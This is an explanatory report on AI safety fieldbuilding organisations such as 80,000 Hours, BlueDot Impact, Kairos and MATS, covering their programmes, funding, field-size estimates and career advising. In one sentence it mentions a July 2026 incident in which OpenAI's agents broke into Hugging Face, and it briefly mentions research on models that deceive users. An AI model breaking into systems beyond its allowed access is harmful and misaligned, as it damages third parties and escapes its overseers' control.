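# Fieldbuilding organisations in AI safety: what each does, where they overlap and how they divide the work

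## What fieldbuilding organisations do and how the field grew

AI safety is the research, engineering and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The worst case people in the field have in mind is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Fieldbuilding increases the number, skill or effectiveness of the people working on AI safety. Funders often call it capacity-building. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes it as "developing talent and creating infrastructure for AI safety".

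Fieldbuilding differs from direct work, which is meant to reduce the risk itself. For example, a researcher who tests whether a model deceives its users does direct work, while anyone who finds her a mentor, teaches her the basics or pays for her desk does fieldbuilding.

The line between them is blurry. A professor can spend most of the week on experiments and still train dozens of students. 80,000 Hours gives the example of SB-1047, a Californian AI bill that was probably many policymakers' first contact with the subject, although its drafters were doing policy work rather than outreach. Many organisations do both on purpose. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, publishes papers and runs a fellowship. The distinction matters when someone tries to measure the size of the field.

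### From first contact to a job

A software engineer who has never thought about AI safety might first come across it on the 80,000 Hours Podcast or in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of where AI might lead. A student might first hear about it from a campus group. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that started in mid-2024, funds the organisers of such groups and pairs them with more experienced ones through its Pathfinder programme, which has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100.

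Now she wonders whether she could be useful, and whether that is worth leaving a good job for. She can apply for a call with an adviser at 80,000 Hours, or go to one of the short in-person workshops that Kairos runs for about 30 people at a time. Kairos considers these workshops the best method it knows for people who have already heard the arguments but have not yet acted on them.

Next she has to learn the subject, usually starting with BlueDot Impact, which runs free online courses and has trained over 10,000 people, according to its *About us* page. A course takes 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. BlueDot Impact describes a format in which participants read for two or three hours, then discuss the reading for two hours with about eight peers and a facilitator. If she wants to do technical research herself, she might go on to ARENA, a technical bootcamp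 with a public curriculum. *Programs Directory*, a personal guide to the field, lists ARENA's latest round as May to June 2026.

The next step after reading and exercises is a fellowship, a fixed-term, usually selective and paid programme in which participants work on a project under a mentor. There are many. SPAR, which Kairos runs, expects to take well over 500 mentees in its current round. MATS offers about ten weeks of full-time research with a senior mentor in Berkeley or London, and some fellows get a funded extension of six to twelve months. Pivotal runs for nine weeks in London. Horizon, IAPS and GovAI offer fellowships for people who want to work on policy. The IAPS and GovAI programmes each last three months, and GovAI's had 74 participants in 2025. Tarbell teaches writers AI journalism and pays them a stipend to work in a newsroom.

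Several organisations help people find work in the field. 80,000 Hours has a job board. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database through which programmes and employers share leads about people they have trained or interviewed, with those people's consent. For people without enough savings to make the move, BlueDot Impact's *Grants* offers $20,000 to $200,000 to those moving into the field full-time, and BlueDot has made 84 such awards. Constellation and LISA provide desks and events, where people presumably share much of the informal news about hiring.

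Or she decides that the job she wants does not exist yet and founds an organisation. Catalyze Impact is an incubator for people doing this. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* include a five-day Incubator Week with up to $200,000 in funding, and Kairos and Constellation jointly run the Generator Residency, which gives people three months to launch an idea. Kairos plans another incubator for early 2027. Much of the money for all this comes from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work.

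People in the field call this sequence the talent pipeline. Few people go through every stage, and an experienced machine-learning researcher can skip the first half. The pipeline also seems to have become faster. Kairos used to assume that its most promising participants would need one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. That estimate covers roughly the top 10% of SPAR participants and the top 30% of Pathfinder participants, by Kairos's own ranking, so it isn't a reliable guide for the median newcomer.

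### Which organisation performs which task

In the table below, "Reach" means podcasts, public events and support for student groups. "Advice" includes calls, written guidance and workshops on changing career. "Jobs" means job boards, referrals and candidate databases. Placing a fellow in a newsroom or government office during the programme counts as "Fellowship" instead. "Founding" means help with starting an organisation or project.

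| Organisation | Reach | Advice | Courses | Fellowship | Jobs | Founding | Grants | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | ✓ | ✓ | | | ✓ | | | |
| BlueDot Impact | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Kairos | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | pilot | ✓ | ✓ | |
| ARENA | | | ✓ | | | | | |
| SPAR (part of Kairos) | | | | ✓ | | | | |
| MATS | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | |
| Pivotal | | | | ✓ | | | | |
| Constellation | | | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
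| LISA | | | | | | | | ✓ |
| GovAI | | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | trial |
| IAPS | | | | ✓ | | | | |
| Horizon | | | | ✓ | | | | |
| Tarbell | | | | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Catalyze Impact | | | | | | ✓ | | |
| Coefficient Giving | | | | | | | ✓ | |

BlueDot and Kairos each appear in six of the eight columns, while most of the others appear in one or two. Kairos, at least, only recently became this broad. It had three staff in January 2026 and has since grown to twelve, partly by taking over existing workshops, as it had earlier taken over SPAR. BlueDot's eight-week Deep Field Fellowship in San Francisco doesn't earn it a seventh mark, despite the name, because BlueDot describes it as "years of AI safety context in eight weeks", which makes it closer to a long course than to a project under a mentor.

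Nine of the fifteen rows have a mark under "Fellowship", or eight of fourteen if SPAR is counted as part of Kairos. The mark shows only that these programmes share a format. MATS might well want the same applicants as Pivotal, but it will hardly ever want the same ones as Tarbell.

The organisations also contribute to one another's programmes. Pivotal's fellows work at LISA. MATS has opened a track for founders and fieldbuilders, and one of its mentors is Dewi Erwan, the chief executive of BlueDot. In *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, he offers to help fellows start a safety company or launch a fieldbuilding project, which is much the same help that BlueDot itself gives.

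### How many people work on AI safety

80,000 Hours estimates that the field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025, an average of roughly 50% a year.

The most detailed public count, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), is close to the 2025 figure. It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

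BlueDot Impact gives a larger number. It introduced an October 2026 interview with Erwan by saying that "something like two to three thousand people" work full time on trying to make AI go well. In an earlier post, apparently from late 2025, it gave a figure of about 2,000.

Growth in the field can't fully explain the gap between McAleese's figure of 1,100 and BlueDot's 2,000. McAleese fitted growth rates of 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff, which would raise 1,100 to roughly 1,400 after a year. The two figures also seem to be for the same year, so most of the gap must come from differences in whom each one counts.

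McAleese calculated his total by listing about 120 organisations, looking at team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and making what he calls an intuitive guess for each. This method counts dedicated safety teams but misses people who spend only part of their week on safety. He estimated that Anthropic had 40 technical safety staff and Google DeepMind had 30, but one commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone already had more than 40 people. Another commenter, on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, said that dozens of organisations were missing. McAleese replied that he had never come across the ones the commenter named.

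McAleese's list treats fieldbuilders inconsistently. It includes MATS, Constellation and LISA as technical organisations, with 48 people between them, but omits 80,000 Hours, BlueDot, Kairos, IAPS and Horizon. The total therefore covers more than direct work but not everyone in the field. It also includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 15 each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, whose concerns extend well beyond existential risk. A count of only the people working to prevent extinction would exclude many of these, and would also have to add people McAleese didn't find.

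"Trying to make AI go well" is a much broader criterion. It can cover an economist working on how to share the gains from AI, or an official who cares about safety but works in a ministry that no list of safety organisations would include.

According to 80,000 Hours, nearly 1,000 of the people BlueDot has reached now hold full-time AI safety roles. If McAleese's count of 1,100 were right, almost everyone in the field would be a BlueDot alum, which is implausible. Either his count is far too low or 80,000 Hours is using "AI safety role" more broadly, and probably both are true. Even in a field of 3,000, BlueDot alumni would make up about a third, which is conceivable because people who already work in AI safety can take the courses too.

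The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. McAleese assumed that each organisation had its present headcount from the day it opened, so DeepMind enters the data with 30 safety staff in 2010. This overstates the early headcounts and understates growth. A commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people working on existential risk from AI, whereas the model gives about 50, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. The 80,000 Hours estimate of a few dozen people in 2017 is closer to that recollection than the fitted curve is. Another commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years keep rising with each revision, and inferred that he is probably still undercounting by 50% to 100%. That inference is weakened by the fact that part of the upward revision came from the headcount assumption and not from newly discovered people.

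MATS has commissioned a more thorough survey. In the spring of 2026 a contractor spent several weeks trying to find every organisation working on AI safety, whether through research, policy or training, and to establish its headcount and annual spending, almost entirely from public information. The contractor's account, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), leaves the results to a formal report that MATS was expected to publish later in the year, but it describes how hard the counting was. One funder was listed in senior positions at several organisations because he had taken on advisory roles along with his grants. The count leaves out contractors, including the one who did it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles research expenses for 26 groups, and many of the projects it supports have nothing to do with AI. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, spends perhaps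 10% to 25% of its effort on AI risk, so it is unclear how many of its staff to count. The search also turned up websites that someone had built in a weekend and never updated.

Any total in the low thousands therefore depends a good deal on judgement. The field has clearly grown, but how much of the growth fieldbuilders caused is an open question. 80,000 Hours attributes part of it to the surge of interest in AI after large language models arrived, and much of the rest to deliberate recruiting and training. Its main evidence is a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% of whom named a particular fieldbuilding project among the main influences on their choice of career. This is some evidence of fieldbuilders' effect, but the survey covered people who had joined the field, relied on their own account of why, and came from the funder that pays for many such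 projects. 80,000 Hours is also a fieldbuilder making the case for fieldbuilding.

Events outside fieldbuilders' control can sharply increase interest in the field. SPAR received 6,000 applications for its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Kairos reports that many applicants cite Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, or the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. Kairos also says that a growing share of the applications is weak, although the number of strong ones has risen too.

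## Reaching people and advising them on careers

When interest rises suddenly, articles and videos can serve more people with almost no extra work, but career advice takes an adviser's time for each person. 80,000 Hours provides both. Anyone can read its website, but most people who apply for an advising call don't get one.

80,000 Hours is named after the rough number of working hours in a career. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. For years the organisation covered many problems, including pandemics, nuclear war and factory farming, although it has ranked AI first since 2016, according to its *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). It now concentrates almost entirely on AI. According to its strategy as of May 2026, the problems it works on include power-seeking AI systems,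 extreme concentration of power and AI-enabled biological risks.

### The audience and what it costs to find

In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) counted 6.6 million website visits in 2024 and about 579,000 hours of engagement with its content, nearly two-thirds of which came from the podcast. It also had 560,000 newsletter subscribers and gave away 32,000 books that year. A new video team then released a 34-minute film about *AI 2027*, which drew 5.1 million views within months. Total engagement in the first part of 2025 was more than double that of all of 2024, mostly because of video. A new edition of the organisation's career guide, with two chapters on AI, was due from Penguin Random House in May 2026.

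For most of these products, 80,000 Hours puts the cost of one more user at approximately zero. It can therefore afford readers outside its target audience, which is English-speaking students and professionals of unusual ability, typically aged 18 to 45, who want to help others impartially. (It counts the language models that serve such people as part of the audience too.)

Attracting a visitor can be expensive, even though serving one who has already arrived costs almost nothing. Over two and a half years, 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and sponsored YouTube segments. Its newsletter list doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, but in the second quarter of 2025 the organisation found in an internal analysis that the advertisements weren't attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It cut its marketing spending from about $3 million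 a year to about $1 million and moved effort towards its own videos and other unpaid channels.

80,000 Hours' *Half-year update*, which covers the second half of 2025, attributes slower newsletter growth and a fall in website visits to the cut in marketing. The cut was still worthwhile if the missing visitors would rarely have changed career. 80,000 Hours hasn't said how much it was spending per promising user, so other programmes can't use that figure as a benchmark. They can copy its decision to judge a campaign by who arrived and what they did next, because subscriber numbers alone would have made this one look like a success.

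80,000 Hours as a whole cost $10.4 million in 2024 and had the equivalent of 37 full-time staff and contractors, up from $3.2 million and 15 in 2020. It reached 50 staff around the start of 2026, including 12 in career services and 15 in operations. A reader of its review on the Effective Altruism Forum divided total costs by engagement hours and found that the cost per hour rose from $14.90 in 2022 to $18.00 in 2024. The calculation is crude because the costs include advising and the job board but the hours don't. Video will have brought the figure down sharply since. It is less clear whether an hour of video has as much effect as an hour of podcast, and 80,000 Hours suspects that its YouTube audience may be less engaged.

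### From an application to an introduction

Suppose the software engineer from the previous section has listened to the podcast for a year and wants to talk to someone. According to 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, the application takes about ten minutes. She has to write a couple of paragraphs about her current thinking, but she doesn't need a settled plan.

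80,000 Hours uses an automated system to make the first assessment of each application. It developed the system's criteria from over 20,000 applications that staff had reviewed by hand and over 6,000 calls. When the organisation is highly confident that staff would make the same decision, the system's decision may take effect without human review. In many other cases, a member of staff reviews it. Applicants usually hear back within about two weeks and can ask for another review if they think the decision was wrong.

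The reviewers look for people who make social impact a main career goal, think about it analytically, already know the basic ideas and could do well in a demanding job. An interest in reducing risks from AI helps a lot. The reviewers aim to choose the people a call would help most, so they may turn down an excellent applicant because no adviser knows of a suitable role or contact that month.

80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls in 2024, or about one call for every seven applications, compared with about one for every three in 2020. Over those four years, applications grew tenfold and calls less than fivefold.

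An applicant who is accepted picks an adviser, sends some more information and can prepare with a chatbot before the video call. 80,000 Hours' *Open position* (2026), an advertisement for new advisers, describes what an adviser has to decide on the spot: what the applicant is unusually good at, whether she has a realistic picture of the problem, and which introduction or objection is most likely to change what she does next. The applicant often knows her own field better than the adviser does.

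Afterwards the adviser may introduce the person they advised to a researcher or hiring manager, suggest particular jobs and stay in touch. The team has also made small grants when a lack of money was delaying a career move. Zac Kenton, now a research scientist at Google DeepMind, says introductions from 80,000 Hours played a big part in his getting an internship at the Mila research institute. Advice can also help people from unrelated fields. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* is by someone who had previously written and edited mostly about religion and medieval history, and who says that conversations with an adviser in 2023 helped lead to a first full-time role in AI safety.

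Advising calls are expensive compared with a web page. 80,000 Hours had four advisers at the end of 2025 and aimed for roughly 300 calls in the following quarter. At the advertised London salary of £105,000 to £125,000, adviser pay alone comes to about £350 to £420 a call. The organisation wants to hire up to three more advisers and expects each to hold 10 to 12 conversations a week, about twice the pace of that target. Seven advisers each holding 11 calls a week for 46 weeks would manage around 3,500 a year, little more than a third of the number of applications received in 2024.

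80,000 Hours has an AI career adviser, which it describes as experimental and which anyone can use without applying. It reads a CV and suggests problems, jobs and internships. Individual advice could then cost almost as little to provide as an article, although hiring managers will presumably give more weight to an introduction from a person they trust.

80,000 Hours reports that 95% of the people its human advisers speak to would recommend the service to a friend, and 76% said they had changed their plans to something of higher impact. Advisees in 2024 rated the usefulness of their calls at 6.03 out of 7 on average. People clearly like the calls, but these figures are weaker evidence of the calls' impact. Advisees had been selected as likely to benefit, they judged the impact of their new plans themselves, probably with the adviser's view fresh in mind, and they may not have acted on those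 plans yet. On its Substack *About* page, 80,000 Hours claims to have supported over 1,000 people in moving into work on AI risk. That would be a huge contribution to a field of a few thousand people, but "supported" includes resources and research as well as calls. 80,000 Hours also admitted that its 2025 review was "more positively framed" than usual, because it had kept the review short and challenges are harder to write about clearly.

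### The decision to concentrate on AI

80,000 Hours had no permanent chief executive for most of 2023. It was then part of Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022, the head of 80,000 Hours left to run Effective Ventures' British arm and did not return. FTX's founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. Niel Bowerman took over 80,000 Hours in January 2024. The organisation completed its separation from Effective Ventures on 1 April 2025 and became two British entities, a company that runs the programmes and a charity that receives donations and owns the intellectual property. It expected the separation to give it more legal, financial and reputational independence.

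In March 2025, a few weeks before the separation, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Internally, it defines AGI as a system that performs at least as well as half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its stated reasons were mostly about timing. It thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that people could still influence the laws and norms around AGI before these became fixed. It also thought it had too few staff to cover AI properly and keep writing about everything else.

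The change affected some programmes much more than others. Under a plan Bowerman posted, the share of podcast episodes about AI would rise from about 40% to about 80%. The web team would stop writing articles on unrelated subjects but keep the old ones up. The job board would still list other roles but set a higher bar for them. Advising would barely change, because advisers already favoured applicants interested in AI.

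Commenters under the 80,000 Hours announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum objected at length, though many agreed that AI was extremely important. One commenter, Rockwell, thought the new direction valuable but wanted it under a new name, because a general careers service with thirteen years of work and public trust would be very hard to replace. Another, zdgroff, who works on AI full-time, cited a survey in which about 30% of people in effective altruism said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause.

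Staff conceded much of this. Arden Koehler, who leads the website, thought the audience could plausibly shrink, though she hoped the urgency would attract older people whom the earlier message hadn't interested. Chana Messinger, who runs the video team, called the loss of newcomers to effective altruism "definitely a hit" but still thought the change was worth it. They had considered a second website, but building an audience for it would have taken time, and Koehler thought readers of the existing site would still not learn what its authors believed mattered most.

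Total engagement with 80,000 Hours rose because of video, but visits to its website fell, which it attributes to the marketing cut. Neither trend shows whether it still reaches the people its critics were worried about, those who arrive through global health or animal welfare and take AI seriously two years later, because counts of views and visits don't distinguish them from the rest of the audience.

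Organisers of university groups had a more practical complaint. Noah Birnbaum, who helped run one at the University of Chicago, said it would probably stop referring students to calls with 80,000 Hours at the end of its introductory programme, because it had presented the calls as advice on every kind of high-impact career. 80,000 Hours suggested that groups offer several advisers and explain what each one favours. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at DeepMind, thought the change was an improvement because students should know beforehand if the advice leads towards AI. He is right about honesty, but students who want to work on malaria, for example, now have one fewer place to ask for advice.

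Readers also raised the bet on short timelines. Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI progress levelled off. Koehler accepted that it might suffer, but said she would still feel good about having expressed uncertain views honestly. Another reader, untanglerfish, proposed that the organisation commit in advance to specific conditions for returning to a broader focus, such as AI investment falling below a stated sum or models failing a stated benchmark by 2030. The announcement had promised only to identify warning signs and had set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course.

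Early in 2026, 80,000 Hours moved its forecast towards its critics' view. It replaced "AGI by 2030" in the announcement with "within the next decade" and explained that it now considered AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030. It kept the same strategy. The new forecast didn't require a change, because a problem that arrives in 2033 can still deserve most of an organisation's attention in 2026. But the later dates do weaken the argument that there was no time to build a second website.

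The public message also became more urgent. The 2025 announcement had said that not everyone trying to maximise the impact of their career should work on AI. In November 2026 the podcast host Rodriguez (2026), in *It’s still up to us in 2027*, asked listeners who were working on other important problems to stop and switch. She thinks the next year could be the last in which most people can make a difference. Borrowing from Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving, she calculates that if a move takes three months and only a year remains, a month's delay loses more than 10% of the nine useful months left. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that only a year remains. With five years left, a month's delay would lose under 2% of the useful time. Rodriguez also disclosed that Coefficient Giving is one of the biggest funders of 80,000 Hours and funds some of the groups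 she went on to recommend.

She is appealing to people who have spent years on vaccines, malaria or factory farming, many of whom presumably found those careers through the broad version of effective altruism that 80,000 Hours used to promote. Calling on them now makes sense if AGI comes very soon, but if it takes until the mid-2030s, the field will want more such people, and fewer organisations are producing them. Messinger mentioned this danger in 2025, calling it "eating the seed corn".

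### Advisers for other audiences

Probably Good gives career advice across many causes and is the closest organisation to what 80,000 Hours used to be. 80,000 Hours names Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers as organisations still doing work it has moved away from. A student who hasn't chosen a problem to work on should probably start with Probably Good.

Other advisers specialise by career stage or profession. Successif works with mid-career and senior professionals who want to move into reducing risks from AI. High Impact Professionals also serves experienced people but isn't limited to AI, and Consultants for Impact helps management consultants find work that does more good. Unlike students deciding what to study, experienced professionals need to know which organisations would use their experience, how much less they would earn and whether they would have to start again in a junior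 role.

80,000 Hours is moving towards serving the same people. It aims its website mostly at the younger end of its audience, but its advisers already speak to people at every stage, and it plans to reach more senior audiences, according to its advertisement. One of its advisers previously spent two years advising hundreds of management consultants. Someone mid-career can reasonably apply to two or three of these services, since applying takes little time and the advisers will know different employers.

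AISafety.com helps people find these services. *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* (Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues, 2026) lists the site's eleven resource pages. They include a map of the field and pages on self-study courses, communities, events and training programmes, funders, media, volunteer projects, jobs, donations and resources for founders. Another page lists advisers who offer calls on how to contribute to AI safety, which is useful to the six in seven applicants for whom 80,000 Hours has no slot.

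The site duplicates less than it might seem to. Its jobs page is a filtered subset of the 80,000 Hours database, so nobody has to collect the same vacancies twice. The founders' page exists largely because Ryan Kidd of MATS kept sending people the same set of links and suggested that someone publish them. A directory like this has to be current to be useful, and Robertson and colleagues say they put a lot of work into updating it. But the engineer can't tell from a list which of the advisers on it would understand her situation.

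### How advice and first impressions go wrong

Some errors in career advising happen when applicants are screened, before any call takes place. 80,000 Hours checks its automated reviewer against staff decisions, which shows how well the system imitates staff. If staff overlook a certain kind of applicant, such as a nurse who is good at running organisations, the system will too. To find such mistakes, the organisation would have to give calls to a random sample of the people it would normally reject and see how they got on.

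On the call, the adviser may push someone towards work that doesn't suit them. One forum commenter, Jason, described a range from counselling that starts from the client's own aims to recruiting for a cause, and thought that 80,000 Hours had moved towards recruiting. An organisation can recruit openly and with good intentions, but advisees should still know that their adviser has a view about what work they should do.

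It is also easy to underestimate how hard the move is. Rodriguez says that people drop out reasonably often once they see how much work a switch takes, and that good applicants may hear nothing back from employers. She deserves credit for including this in an otherwise forceful appeal. It is sensible to test the move before resigning, with an online course, a small project and a few applications. The first steps she suggests are about that size.

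Advice can also suit the person and still be bad for the world, so advisees' satisfaction scores can't show whether it did good overall. In a comment on the 80,000 Hours announcement, Geoffrey Miller argued that the organisation had done a lot of harm by encouraging people to join AI companies and improve them from within, because the companies hired safety-minded people and raced ahead anyway. He thinks there may be no safe way to build AGI for centuries. Koehler disagreed with that premise but agreed that work on a pause would fall within the organisation's new focus.

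A bad first impression probably matters more than any of this, at least if 80,000 Hours is right that a small share of people have most of the impact. Losing one of those people would then outweigh gaining many ordinary subscribers. The loss is also hard to detect, because people who leave the site annoyed don't fill in surveys.

The response to 80,000 Hours' 2025 announcement gives some idea of how an organisation's tone can put people off. Nick Laing wrote that a week earlier he would have called 80,000 Hours a great organisation and told people to check it out, despite thinking it a bit too focused on AI. After reading the upbeat post, which hardly acknowledged what others would lose, he wasn't sure what he would say. Bowerman apologised, and Koehler, who had reviewed the text for clarity, wished she had done more to show that its writers understood the costs. Laing thanked them warmly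 for their replies, but most people who are put off by an organisation's tone don't contact it to say so.

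## Introductory courses, student groups and technical bootcamps

People who can't get a call with an adviser can still start learning about AI safety right away. BlueDot Impact puts its course materials online for anyone to read and offers complete newcomers a free 90-minute course that they can take alone. People only have to apply if they want a place in a discussion group. Students may find a similar group on campus, and people who can already program and want to do research can spend a month at a bootcamp such as ARENA.

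### How a BlueDot course works

Most people start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* course. BlueDot says it is for professionals who want to redirect their skills, people heading for research or governance roles who want an overview first, and newcomers who are serious about making a big change. Recent groups have included teachers, lawyers and community organisers.

BlueDot Impact gives more weight to the application than to the CV. In April 2026 it was rejecting more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy and about 75% of those to its governance course. It had turned down people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications, and accepted people with modest job titles who were already acting on their concern, for example by writing, building things or talking to people in the field. Dozens of applicants every round gave their plan as "apply for fellowships", which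 BlueDot considered too vague. Its staff also used the application to judge how someone would behave in a small group working through hard material.

If BlueDot accepts the engineer, she tells it when she is free and it tries to match her with a group. She can take the course over five days or five weeks. She reads about what drives AI progress, then how AI could cause harm, then possible defences. The unit on harm offers four threats to study more closely: concentration of power, catastrophic pandemics, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over more of the economy and government. The reading on each takes 45 to 85 minutes.

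In *How I facilitate*, an August 2026 post for BlueDot Impact, Chris Strahle, a doctor by training who facilitates BlueDot groups, explains how he runs a session. Two days beforehand, he reminds everyone to do the reading and asks which option each person is preparing, so they don't all choose the same one. He writes out his own answers to the exercises because he finds it easier to challenge someone's answer when he can compare it with his own. Before the call, participants add what they learned and what still puzzles them to a shared document. They spend the first few minutes of the call commenting on each other's notes, and later discuss the exercises in breakout rooms while Strahle moves between them on mute. If someone talks for more than a minute or two, he raises his hand. If they carry on, he summarises their point and passes to the next person.

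Strahle used to let people who hadn't prepared sit in silently. They still disrupted the session and often turned up unprepared the next time, so he now asks them to reschedule. Other facilitators may be more lenient. But since the reading is free, most of the value of taking part comes from the other people on the call, and an unprepared participant reduces that value for everyone.

In early 2023 BlueDot Impact's main course, described in *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, consisted of eight weeks of discussion followed by four weeks of project work, at around four hours a week. AGI Strategy still asks participants to produce something, but the technical project is now a separate course. In BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, participants spend 25 hours extending a paper or improving research code. They join a one-hour group check-in with an expert each week and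 publish a write-up at the end. Some have reproduced findings from METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and others have fixed problems in TransformerLens, a software library for studying the inside of language models.

In the January 2026 round, Ivan Wiryadi used this time to test whether an existing method for detecting high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activity still worked in Indonesian. On one model, the detector's average score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. He found that the method lost much more accuracy, 6% to 13%, when moved from artificial training examples to realistic ones. The result is small but useful, and BlueDot Impact named the project an outstanding submission, so the typical project is presumably weaker.

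After finishing a BlueDot course, participants receive a certificate and join the alumni community, where they hear about jobs and fellowships. They can also apply for BlueDot's grants or come back as facilitators. BlueDot reports that 25% of its graduates find what it calls impactful roles within six months.

### Which courses BlueDot runs and what they leave out

The table combines the audiences and hours that BlueDot Impact gave in July 2026 with newer details from its course pages, including the one for *Frontier AI Governance*.

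| Course | Hours | Main audience | Expected background |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 | Newcomers and professionals changing direction | None in particular |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | Machine-learning researchers, software engineers, policy staff who need technical depth | Basic grasp of how language models are trained |
| Frontier AI Governance | 40 | Technical people exploring policy, professionals in fields such as law and diplomacy, people considering a governance career | Some familiarity with AI capabilities and risks |
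| Biosecurity | 30 | Engineers, scientists, policy staff, entrepreneurs | No biology needed |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 25 | Software engineers and early-career researchers | Coding, plus the technical course or equivalent knowledge |

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* course covers methods for training safer models, tests for dangerous behaviour, and interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In the unit on testing, participants can choose to examine the safety tests of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta.

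Many rejected applicants seem to have wanted subjects that BlueDot doesn't teach, such as how companies can comply with the EU AI Act or ISO 42001 (a standard for managing AI inside an organisation), bias in hiring software, or ways of measuring fairness. BlueDot thought that most of the people it rejected from its governance course were reasonable candidates who had applied to the wrong course. Its posts now direct them to other providers.

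BlueDot's governance course required AGI Strategy or equivalent knowledge in April and took 25 hours in July. By November BlueDot had lengthened it to 40 hours and dropped the requirement. The course still relies heavily on American examples, although it also covers Britain, the EU, China and international coordination. It doesn't include a research placement, so someone who wants to do supervised policy research still needs a fellowship.

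One participant makes a more basic criticism in *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy Course*, writing that many conversations about AGI strategy assume strong institutions, reliable infrastructure and coordinated government, and that many parts of the world have none of these. The participant liked having to turn ideas into a project and used theirs to work on this gap. BlueDot could address the criticism fairly easily by adding readings, but finding facilitators who have worked in government in such places would be harder.

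BlueDot designed most of this range in 2025. After OpenAI announced o3, a model that did far better on reasoning tests than many experts had expected, BlueDot had concluded that its existing courses weren't comprehensive enough. According to BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision*, its staff interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety, who disagreed about how soon dangerous systems would arrive and whether governments should centralise control of them. BlueDot responded by adopting "defence in depth", the idea that several independent safeguards are safer than one because each will sometimes fail. Its five layers are preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining what models can do, helping society withstand attacks, and adapting to the economic changes that follow. BlueDot teaches people about pandemics because they belong to the fourth layer.

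The plan also included a course called Defensive Engineering, for people who build resilient infrastructure, but it wasn't among the four discussion courses offered in November 2026.

### From reading groups to an organisation of twenty

BlueDot grew out of effective altruism. Dewi Erwan, one of its founders, had run Effective Altruism Cambridge, according to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). The reading groups that became BlueDot started at the University of Cambridge in 2021, when people who wanted to learn about AI safety had no courses to take and few people to talk to. After its founding in 2022, BlueDot taught alternative proteins, such as plant-based meat, as well as AI. It has since dropped that subject, narrowing its range much as 80,000 Hours later did.

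BlueDot Impact had 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022. It trained 900 people in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and began running courses monthly in 2025. It moved to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. By November 2026 it had 20 staff and planned to have 50 within a year.

The yearly figures to 2024 add up to 4,800, which fits the total of about 5,000 that BlueDot Impact gave in 2025. BlueDot therefore added about 5,200 people in just under two years to reach 10,000 by November 2026. That is roughly 2,700 a year, fewer than in 2024. The true total could be well above 10,000, since BlueDot gives only a round number, but the courses have clearly not grown as fast as the staff, who numbered only five when BlueDot announced its start-up studio, apparently in late 2025.

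BlueDot's funding has also grown. It has raised $71 million in total and awarded $12.6 million of that as grants. Much of the earlier money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support* (2024) records a recommended grant of about $5 million over two years. A larger grant of $25,649,888 over three years followed. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, lists this grant without a date, but the amount matches the $25 million that BlueDot says it raised in 2025.

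Together these two grants come to $30.6 million, around nine-tenths of the $34 million BlueDot had raised by the time it announced the studio. Because one funder had given both, BlueDot would have been in serious trouble if that funder had changed its mind. It has since raised another $37 million and may be less exposed now, depending on who gave that money.

BlueDot Impact's new money goes towards more than teaching because, as it says in its profile on the jobs site Impactpool, "training alone isn't enough". It wants participants to end up working on the problems they have studied. When it announced the studio, it also believed that 100,000 people needed to be working full-time on AI safety by 2030. Even if everyone who has ever taken a BlueDot course joined the field, they would fill about a tenth of those positions. Most of the positions don't exist yet, so somebody would have to found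 the organisations that offer them.

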